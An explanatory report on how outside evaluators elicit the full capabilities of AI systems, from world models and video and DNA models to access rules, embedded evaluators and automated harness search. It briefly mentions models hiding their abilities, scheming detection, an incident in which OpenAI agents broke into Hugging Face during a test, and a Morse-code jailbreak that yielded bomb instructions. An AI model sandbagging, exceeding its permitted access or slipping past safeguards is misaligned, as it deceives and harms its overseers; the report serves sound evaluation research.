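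*CriticJEPA* (2026) also improves the proposals without changing the model. For 18 world models, it trained small networks to suggest actions, using each model's own training recordings. On a maze task, success rose and planning took less computation. Both methods need recordings of the kind the model learned from. An outside evaluator who has only the weights can still run a larger search, but will find it harder to improve the proposals.

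The known-solution test requires a solution, which an evaluator may not have for a task that no one has done before. A scoring failure on one task also does not prove that the model would rank every solution badly. The result can depend on which copy of the model is tested. When Jia and colleagues ran the Push-T models at lower numerical precision, the failures changed from search failures to scoring failures. An evaluator with a compressed copy might blame the original model for errors that the compression caused.

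### DreamerV3 plans during training

Some systems use a world model only while they learn. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which has three networks. The world model predicts the next state and the reward, the actor (or policy) chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The actor trains on 16-step sequences that the world model predicts, and the critic estimates the reward after those steps.

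At test time the actor responds directly to what it observes, choosing its actions "without lookahead planning". The computation for searching is done during training, so a tester has no planning setting to increase.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The best-known task is finding a diamond in Minecraft, which requires first gathering materials and making a series of tools, and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, without learning from recordings of human play. Each agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor.

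The actor's score shows what the system learned for one reward, but the world model may support much more. An evaluator could write a new reward, such as one for building a bridge, and train a new actor on the same world model's predictions, perhaps with no further play in the real game. Hafner and colleagues did not try this, but one of their experiments makes it more plausible. Performance suffered much less when they stopped the rewards from shaping the world model's internal description than when they stopped the model from learning to reconstruct its inputs. The description therefore seems to contain a good deal of information that is not specific to one reward. To test for such abilities, an evaluator needs the world model as well as the actor, and needs to know which situations the agent visited in training, because the predictions are probably unreliable elsewhere.

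### Prompting a video model

Video generators are also predictors, since they take a first frame and a description and produce the frames that might follow. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting alone could get new abilities out of Google's Veo 3, as it does with language models. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones.

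The method resembles the few-shot prompt that gets a language model to translate. The tester chooses a first frame and an instruction so that the natural continuation of the video solves the task. To test maze solving, for example, the researchers supplied an image of a maze with a red circle at the start and a green one at the end, and asked for a video in which the red circle slides along the path. The model solved 78% of 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

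Knowledge of the training data helps here too. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to mark the objects in a picture and turn the background a plain colour, it scored 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one, where 1 is a perfect match. They suggest that the many green-screen videos on the internet explain the difference. GPT-4 similarly succeeded with ciphers that are common in web text.

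Wording made a larger difference when the model had to complete a pattern to make it symmetrical. The success rate on a first attempt was 40 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst for familiar shapes, and 64 points higher for random patterns. Results also depend on which frame is scored, because Veo often keeps animating after it finishes a task, so the last frame may be wrong even if an earlier one was right. Scoring the best frame gives a higher success rate, but picking that frame requires knowing the answer.

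For these reasons, Wiedemer and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the model can do. Better elicitation might also fix one of the failures. On visual analogies that involve reflecting or rotating an object, both models scored below chance, which is one in three. A model with no grasp of the task should score near chance. A lower score means that it errs in a consistent direction, which METR treats as a sign of a spurious failure.

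A language model that rewrites prompts can make it harder to tell which part of a system has an ability. Google's interface passes each prompt through such a model before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably found the solution for some tasks, such as Sudoku. They also tested a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mazes, symmetry and robot navigation. It could not reliably solve these from the picture, so the video model probably solved them itself. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) handles the problem by switching the rewriter off where the provider allows it. For two models in the Wan series, it compares the built-in rewriter with one of its own. Evaluators need to know that a rewriter exists to do either.

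Later tests have been less favourable to video models. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) covers 12 kinds of reasoning and concludes that the models are "not yet reliable" on their own. They had particular trouble with long chains of cause and effect and with strict geometry. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) found that a video's visual quality is a poor indicator of its reasoning. Kling 1.6, for example, scored 77.0% for visual quality but 1.6% for reaching the right result.

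He, Wei and colleagues (2026) suspected that some earlier tests were unfair because many used line drawings and diagrams, which are easy to produce in bulk but look unlike most of the videos the models learned from. In controlled comparisons, the models broke the rules or produced collapsing scenes more often with abstract pictures than with realistic ones. Their benchmark, *VGI-Bench*, therefore uses realistic pictures in its 27 tasks and scores both the result and whether the video followed the rules along the way. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0%. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one leading model solved and at least one failed in an early trial, so this score is useful for comparing models but does not measure what share of visual problems they can solve.

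Researchers also disagree about how video models solve problems, which affects what a tester should try. Wiedemer and colleagues proposed that each frame works like a step in a chain of thought, so a longer video would give the model more room to reason. But most current video models use diffusion, which starts with random noise in all frames at once and removes it over a series of steps. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded the model's guess at the final video after each of these steps. In 72% of the 200 examples they inspected by eye, an early guess showed several solutions at once, such as two routes through a maze, and later steps kept one.

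They then replaced part of the process with noise. Replacing every frame at a single step lowered the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame at every step lowered it much less. This is weaker evidence than the decoded guesses, because noise in every frame destroys more information than noise in one. Still, it led them to an elicitation method that the chain-of-frames account would not suggest. They ran three copies of the model from different random starting points and merged their internal states partway through, which preserves more candidate solutions, and they report better reasoning. A study by He and colleagues found that later steps in the same process mostly polish an early guess and seldom correct a wrong one. If so, trying many starting points should help more than adding steps.

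### A model of DNA

Some predictors work with neither camera images nor human language. Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released in 2025, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, which is written in a four-letter alphabet. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports training it on 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion weights and can take a million letters of context. Evo 2 is built and trained much like a pretrained language model, but it has had no chat training and cannot understand a question in English.

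One way to draw on what it has learned is to read its probabilities, as Hu and Frank did to test language models' grammar. The score of a sequence is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each letter in turn:

score = log P(letter 1) + log P(letter 2 | letter 1) + …

To estimate whether a change to a gene matters, the tester compares the log-probabilities the model gives the normal and changed sequences. If the model gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.90 and the altered letter 0.01, and the probabilities for the rest of the sequence stay the same, the change lowers the log-probability by ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. Harmful changes tend to disappear over generations, so they are rare in the genomes the model was trained on, and a large drop suggests that the change does damage. But a change can also be rare because the training data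 contain few relatives of the organism. To decide how large a drop is meaningful, the tester therefore needs some genes in which the effects of changes are already known.

A tester can also give Evo 2 the beginning of a sequence and let it continue. This context does the job that instructions do for a chatbot. Given a stretch of yeast DNA, the model is likely to produce a continuation that resembles yeast DNA, and given the start of a gene, it is likely to produce the rest of that gene. The tester also chooses how much context to supply. If the information that determines a gene's behaviour lies 50,000 letters away, the model can't use it when given only the nearest 5,000.

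Evo 2 needs a second model to generate DNA with a particular property. Brixi and colleagues used search during generation to control epigenomic structure, which includes how open each stretch of DNA is to the proteins that read it. Evo 2 generated pieces of sequence, and Enformer and Borzoi, existing models that predict openness from sequence, scored them. The search kept the pieces that best fit the desired pattern and continued from there.

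Search can greatly raise the chance that a whole design fits the pattern. If a design has 20 pieces and each proposal has a 10% chance of fitting, the chance that all 20 fit without search is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the search can choose among 30 proposals for each piece, at least one fits about 95.8% of the time, and the whole design fits about 42% of the time. With 60 proposals per piece, the whole design fits about 96% of the time. Brixi and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration in biology that results improve with more computation at generation time.

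This arrangement reverses the roles in V-JEPA 2, where the predictor scores candidates generated by random sampling. Evo 2 instead generates the candidates, and another model scores them. A long search may find sequences that the scoring model overrates, just as a robot's planner can be misled by errors in its world model, and only laboratory tests can show whether the DNA behaves as predicted. An evaluator also has to know that a suitable scoring model exists. When someone releases a better one, Evo 2 can do more with the same weights.

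### What a test of the predictor alone can rule out

An evaluator who receives only the predictor, without a planner, cost function or second model, can still reach some firm negative conclusions by testing its predictions. If a world model gives the same prediction whatever action it receives, then every action sequence has the same cost, and no planner can use the model to choose between them. The evaluator can check this by changing the action and seeing whether the prediction changes in the right way. This check resembles Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying.

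A model also cannot help with a task if its predictions leave out what separates success from failure. Suppose the compressed description is the same for a full cup and an empty one. A planner using this description may carry the cup to the table, but it has no way to prefer plans that avoid spilling. Assran and colleagues accept that V-JEPA 2's abilities are limited by the information in its learned description. An evaluator can look for such gaps by checking whether any simple classifier can use the description to distinguish real successes from real failures. A failure with one cost function is much weaker evidence of a gap, since another cost function might make better use of the same description.

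A model with poor average accuracy can still support good planning. If it adds the same error to the cost of every action sequence, the ranking doesn't change, and the planner makes the same choice as it would with perfect predictions. Zhang and Li's planners also succeeded in most episodes even though their rankings were often wrong, because a wide search and repeated replanning compensated for the errors. A threshold on predictive accuracy would therefore be a poor way to decide which models can be deployed.

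A negative conclusion also applies only to the weights that the evaluator tested. After its first stage of training, V-JEPA 2 did not accept actions as input, so a tester would have correctly reported that no planner could use it to move a robot arm. Assran and colleagues then made this possible by training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, about 0.006% as many hours as the first stage had used, without changing the original network.

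## What outside evaluators are told about training

Meta's researchers limited their robot's movements to 13 cm because they knew that larger movements were rare in its training data. An outside evaluator of a commercial system has to get such facts from the developer, work them out by experiment, or do without them. How much the developer shares therefore affects how well the evaluator can elicit the system's abilities.

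Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what a developer can offer into model access, information about the model, and time. They distinguish three depths of model access:

- With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought.
- *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities of its tokens, and lets the evaluator fine-tune it on chosen data.
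- *White-box* access opens up everything inside the model and lets the evaluator write the formula that fine-tuning optimises. Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's own reward would probably need this depth.

Charnock and colleagues then combine access, information and time into three levels. The table leaves out what evaluators learn about safeguards and the developer's own tests.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
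|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including earlier snapshots and a version without refusal training | Grey-box | White-box |
| Training data | Topics and sources the developer excluded, risky topics it included, subjects covered in fine-tuning | Same as Level 1 | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Tools and harness | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Tool configurations and output settings | Design of the harness |
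| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer Level 2 today. Evaluators at Level 2 can fine-tune a model, but they learn no more about how the developer trained it than evaluators at Level 1 do.

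### What the training information omits

The rows on training data would help an evaluator guess which facts a model has learned. If a developer removed papers on dangerous viruses, for example, a low virology score is less surprising. But even the fullest version of the list in Charnock and colleagues' paper does not include the reward functions, environments or tool formats used in training. Their discussion of Level 3 mentions "post training details" but doesn't specify any.

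Tools and harnesses appear, but as part of the deployed product. Knowing the product's harness helps only if the developer also trained the model in a similar one. An evaluator could receive everything at Level 3 and still not know which file-editing tool Kimi K3 was trained to use.

The omission would be more serious for a system that never learned from text. If the company with the warehouse robot disclosed everything in the Level 3 training-data row, the evaluator might find the range of delivery targets in a breakdown of the recordings, but would not learn that the robot's memory should carry over between shifts. Charnock and colleagues designed their list for evaluators who want to know which dangerous subjects a model's training covered, so it is not surprising that the list omits other facts about training.

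### The EU Code and AEF-1

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Following it is optional, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules on general-purpose AI have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

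The Code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't explain what "appropriate" means, though it does give a figure for time, at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where the risk and the test method require it, evaluators should also receive the document describing the model's intended behaviour, the system prompt, the training data, test sets and past results. Charnock and colleagues read another appendix, on elicitation, as a reason to share the same information and to offer extra access, such as custom fine-tuning, that reduces the risk of under-elicitation and of a model hiding its abilities.

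On paper, the Code could require far more disclosure about training than evaluators now get, but much depends on how regulators interpret "training data". A dataset of solved problems clearly counts, but a simulator that generates a new warehouse for each shift might not.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code also exempts a developer from independent testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety depends partly on similar benchmark scores. If a developer tested its new model with an unsuitable harness, the low scores could make the model look like an older, safer one and exempt it from independent testing.

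The AI Evaluator Forum's separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It recommends giving them information about the training data and process, which could include rewards and environments. It also recommends fine-tuning access when a model's users will be able to fine-tune it.

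### What evaluators have received

In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, a quarter of the time set out in the Code. The Sonnet 4.5 evaluators included Apollo Research and UK AISI. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually can't build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests. METR's elicitation procedure would be hard to complete in a week.

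Giving evaluators more time can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators spend four weeks testing a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

METR received more than black-box access for one of its 2025 evaluations of an OpenAI model, including confirmation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This is a useful check on elicitation because OpenAI could not honestly have confirmed this if it had obtained much better performance. But an evaluator cannot learn from a yes-or-no answer how the developer ran its tests, or whether both sides missed the same ability.

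OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, detailed information, including the design of safety filters, known weaknesses and the scores the filters gave, which helped them attack the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had gone beyond Level 1 on training data. Their survey relies on published accounts, so developers may have told some evaluators more in private.

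### What academic studies report

Many people who test AI models work at universities and have no more access than any customer. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 academic papers evaluating language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the researchers ran the test. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

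Researchers could report these facts without any developer revealing a secret. A reader who does not know the reasoning setting cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the model or the test. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with an index score. They had to estimate the test date for most papers, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

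The losses from several poor settings can compound. In their illustration, nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together leave 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%. This calculation treats the settings as independent, but, as they acknowledge, a better choice on one can make up for a worse choice on another. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change.

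They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist, which they want journals to enforce and funders to require. Such a checklist can record what the researchers did, but not what the developer never told them. Companies seem to be telling the public less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

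### Why developers hold back

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for withholding training details from evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material the company cannot publish. Evaluators often test models from competing companies, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.

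Security is another reason to limit sharing. An evaluator who has the version without refusal training could misuse it, and leaked notes on how to get past a filter would help attackers. Sharing also takes staff time, because someone has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the visitors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is cautious about outside assessments. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports them "where appropriate" as a complement to the companies' own.

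Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. This makes elicitation harder, because a developer who hasn't seen the tasks may not know which facts about training would help.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of valuable information. *Diffuse* information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators study it on the company's own computers and limit how much they can copy out. *Concentrated* information, such as the source of a company's reinforcement learning tasks, fits in a few sentences that an evaluator can remember, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

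Much of what an evaluator needs to know for elicitation is brief, and some of it has little value to a rival. Knowing that a robot's policy expects angles in radians, or that its memory should persist between attempts, would save an evaluator days of work but give a competitor almost nothing. The formula for a reward might be far more useful to a competitor. Developers could therefore share input formats and test conditions long before they are willing to share rewards. OpenAI already publishes the less sensitive kind of information in its prompting guides, because customers need it too. A company that used a new system only internally would not have that reason to publish a guide.

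### Proposed remedies

Charnock and colleagues borrow several safeguards from other industries, including confidentiality agreements, rooms where evaluators read documents under supervision, and accounts that expire. To save staff time, they suggest a single contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate each evaluation from scratch.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a developer who will not disclose much information could offer deeper access to the model instead. Fine-tuning makes this plausible, at least when the evaluator has good demonstrations, but they doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. Information is also of little use to evaluators who have no time to read it, as when a company sends a thick file a week before release.

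Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training run, including fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning environments, reward signals and records of the model's attempts. It wants to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Evaluators could also use this information to design better capability tests, but most of it is missing from Charnock and colleagues' list.

Because companies are unlikely to share everything at once, Apollo proposes starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two nearby snapshots that behave differently. Alternatively, the evaluator could send the developer grading prompts to run on the training data, and the developer would return only the scores. Apollo expects evaluators would still need to see some raw data to write good prompts. The reviews could happen during training, so they need not delay a release.

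### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development.

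Anthropic acted first, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of three tiers, needs approval to publish.

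Leaving out the architecture may do little harm with language models, whose general design is well known, but with a new kind of system, an evaluator might need to know the architecture to find out whether it has a planner that can be enlarged or a target return that can be set.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The assessment was about how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research, but similar redactions in a report on a capability test would keep other evaluators from learning how to elicit the capabilities of similar models.

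OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that they will see code, datasets, intermediate snapshots, and reinforcement learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can design its own elicitation experiments on it.

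This is the most detailed access to training that any of these sources describe, and it covers much of what Charnock and colleagues' list omits. However, its purpose is to find out whether models misbehave or undermine oversight, and none of the four projects aims to measure the most a model could do in biology or cyberattacks. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so its team may not be free to use what it learns for other tests.

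Critics consider the programme too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

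Limits on conversation could directly affect elicitation, because an engineer might mention a quirk of training that nobody had written down. Apollo may talk only to approved OpenAI staff, and it cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees may also hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

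## Would under-elicitation grow after a change of paradigm?

Testers have learned a great deal about how to get good performance out of language models, and much of what they know depends on how developers train them. After a change of paradigm, the leading AI systems would come from a different family, with a different architecture and a different kind of training. One worry is that testers would then miss more of what the systems can do, at least for a while. The argument for this has four premises:

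1. A failed test shows that a system lacks an ability only if the testers tried the conditions under which it would succeed.
2. Those conditions depend on the training regime, which includes the data, the feedback, the environments and the input and output formats.
3. People took years to learn the right conditions for language models, and a new training regime would make part of that knowledge useless.
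4. Developers decide whether to release a system soon after training it, before anyone has had time to learn the new conditions.

If all four are true, a developer or regulator would be more likely to clear a dangerous system by mistake.

### What a failed test is worth

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A failed test is still some evidence that an ability is absent, and the less often the test misses an ability that is there, the stronger that evidence is.

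Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a system has some dangerous ability, and that a system without it always fails their test. Let *m* be the chance that the test misses the ability in a system that has it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system has the ability although it failed the test is

0.2 × *m* / (0.2 × *m* + 0.8)

If the test misses the ability 10% of the time, a system that fails the test still has a 2.4% chance of having the ability. If the test misses it half the time, the chance is 11%. Testers see the same failure in both cases, so they need another way to estimate the miss rate, *m*. For language models, they can draw on years of experience with earlier models.

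Language models already differ in which prompts work best for them. *A Survey on Large Language Models* reports that OPT and BLOOM, with about 175 billion weights each, did not benefit from chain of thought, while two much smaller models, Codex and UL2, did. The cause is unclear, though some researchers suspect that training on code helps. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) added a prompt asking for reasoning to a test of spatial understanding. On one level of the test, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. On another level, it made most models break the required answer format, and the share of valid answers from Mistral-7B fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. These models all learned from text, and a system that learned from something else could differ from them much more.

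### A numerical example

An invented example shows how a larger elicitation gap could change a decision. Suppose the best score a system can reach on a test is 60, and any system that can reach 50 is dangerous. The first testers measure a score that falls short of 60 by an initial gap *g*. The gap then halves every six months as people find better techniques, so after *t* months

measured score = 60 − *g* × (1/2)<sup>*t*/6</sup>

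Suppose the initial gap is 8 for a familiar kind of system. The first test gives 52, which is above the threshold and raises an alarm. If the initial gap is 25 for an unfamiliar system, the first test gives 35. Even if the testers add a 10-point safety margin for poor elicitation, the result is 45 and they clear the system.

| Months after the first test | Gap of 8: measured score | Gap of 25: measured score | Gap of 25: score plus margin |
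|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 8 | 56.8 | 50.1 | 60.1 |
| 12 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 |

The unfamiliar system first measures 50 after about eight months (6 × log<sub>2</sub>(25/10) ≈ 7.9). With the safety margin, it would trigger an alarm after about two months, but only if someone repeated the test.

With a gap of 25 and a margin of 10, testers wrongly clear only systems moderately above the threshold, those with a reachable score between 50 and 65. A stronger system triggers an alarm on the first test despite the poor elicitation. Testers could avoid this mistake by raising the margin to 25, but they would then also raise alarms about familiar systems with a reachable score of only 33, because 33 − 8 + 25 = 50. A margin that suits one paradigm may therefore be much too small or too large for another.

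Nobody has measured how fast elicitation gaps close, but they probably don't close smoothly. Kojima and colleagues more than quadrupled one score by adding a single sentence to their prompt. If gaps close in jumps like this, a tester could repeat an evaluation every month, see the same low score and become wrongly confident. The measured score would then cross the threshold without warning.

### How long people took to learn about GPT-3

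OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Bowman (2023) says in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that GPT-3's ability to learn practical tasks from a few examples seems to have been discovered only after training. The public was already using the model when people discovered that it does better on hard problems if it writes out its reasoning.

How long that second discovery took depends on whether one counts what users knew or only what researchers had published. *NN Inner Monologue* dates it to July 2020, when early customers of OpenAI and players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game, were experimenting with GPT-3. The model failed most simple multiplication problems, but if a user wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step, it could often solve it. Enthusiasts discussed this widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered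 it under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought". In his notes, Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper on chain of thought, and infers that it may not be possible to evaluate models reliably before public release.

People found the technique within about a month, and it took another year and a half to become a measured result that testers generally knew about. An evaluator who read the right forums could have used it in 2020, so the claim that the knowledge "took years" is weaker than the papers' dates suggest. But the quick discovery required many curious people who could try anything they liked in plain English. Few people could experiment this way with a warehouse robot's policy or a model of DNA, so the first discovery might take longer.

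The GPT-3 case also shows that people can understand a system's training and still miss an ability. OpenAI knew that GPT-3 had learned to predict web text. In hindsight, it is easy to see why this hid the technique of prompting the model to show its working. People rarely show all their working on the web, so the model tended to answer at once. *NN Inner Monologue* gives this explanation but says that nobody predicted the discovery.

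A new way of training has already made some of this knowledge obsolete. When OpenAI began to train models to reason, it told users to drop some older prompting techniques. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) likewise advises against putting solved examples in prompts for DeepSeek-R1, because they worsen its performance on complex tasks. Testers still use the same general methods, which include reading transcripts, keeping some tasks back for the final score, taking several attempts and fine-tuning. They had to replace particular prompts and settings, but they could do so quickly because the new models still read and wrote text.

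### Release before discovery

Testers can miss things before release even with a familiar kind of model. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. The model already had the knowledge and the developer had tried to stop it from sharing that knowledge, so this was more a failure to test the safeguards than to test ability. But the testers' problem was the same, since nobody had tried the input that worked.

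Testers are also unlikely to have a complete list of things to try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on prompts and tools. It also says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Early release does help elicitation by letting thousands of people experiment. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 to itself, the users who found step-by-step prompting could not have done so. A developer can get some of this benefit at lower risk by releasing a system to a limited group, or by keeping the weights on its own computers so that it can withdraw access.

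### How different would new systems be?

Several researchers expect something else to replace today's language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that machines should learn world models and plan with them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience, and think human language is unlikely to be the best medium for an agent's reasoning. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects a still undiscovered approach closer to how the brain learns. He thinks it would take very little research to get from its first impressive results to superhuman ability, which would leave testers hardly any time to learn how it works.

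The largest AI companies have meanwhile kept extending language models with reinforcement learning, tools and longer tasks, in effect assuming that they do not need a replacement soon. If they are right, the argument applies only in a weak form, to changes like the one that produced o1.

A language interface could limit under-elicitation even in a new kind of system, because testers could ask for what they want, as people do with the video generator Veo 3. Many commercial products will probably have such an interface, since customers want to give instructions in words. But it helps only with abilities it can reach. If a robot has a layer that turns sentences into reference movements, the policy underneath may be able to perform some movements that no sentence would produce. Developers may also add the interface late, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3's successors to follow instructions,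 so the earliest tests may have to do without it.

Capabilities may also be easy to elicit from some systems that don't use language. A Go program never refuses to play, and a competent outsider with the weights can recover most of its hidden strength by adding search. Under-elicitation is likely to be greatest for systems with unusual inputs that testers don't know how to set, such as a target return or a memory that should carry over between attempts.

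### Automated search for prompts and harnesses

People learned to prompt language models by hand, but AI agents can now do some of this work. DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models, can adjust prompts automatically. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a later method, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), in which one agent writes programs for other agents and draws on an archive of earlier attempts. If such methods work on new kinds of systems, learning to use those systems could take days instead of years.

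Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe one of the best-documented versions. A programming agent, Claude Code, searches for a better harness by repeating three steps:

1. It looks through the code, scores and full transcripts of every harness tried so far, and works out why they failed.
2. It writes new harnesses.
3. The system tests them on a set of practice tasks and saves the results.

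A typical run tests about 60 harnesses. On three text classification tasks, the resulting harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed harness, and used less than a quarter as much added text. On advanced maths problems, a single harness found this way raised the scores of five models not used in the search by an average of 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when programming agents improved.

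Papers on later systems report similar gains. *AutoSaddler* (2026) raised the score on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, from 53% to 62%, and the score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 40% to 50%. An independent second run on GAIA2 reached only 58.6%, so the result depends somewhat on chance. Automation could still matter a great deal. In the invented example, a 10-point gain on the first test would raise the unfamiliar system's score from 35 to 45, and the safety margin would then trigger the alarm.

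It is less clear whether the search uncovers much that repeated attempts would miss. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to improve harnesses and then let each system try every task many times. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges that fit a case, a 20-billion-weight model with the improved harness beat a 120-billion-weight model with the original one by 16 points on a single attempt. After 64 attempts per task, the larger model had solved 60% of tasks at least once and the smaller one 56%. The smaller model with its original harness had already solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The new harness lost 4 of these and added 7, so most of the improvement came from solving the same tasks more often.

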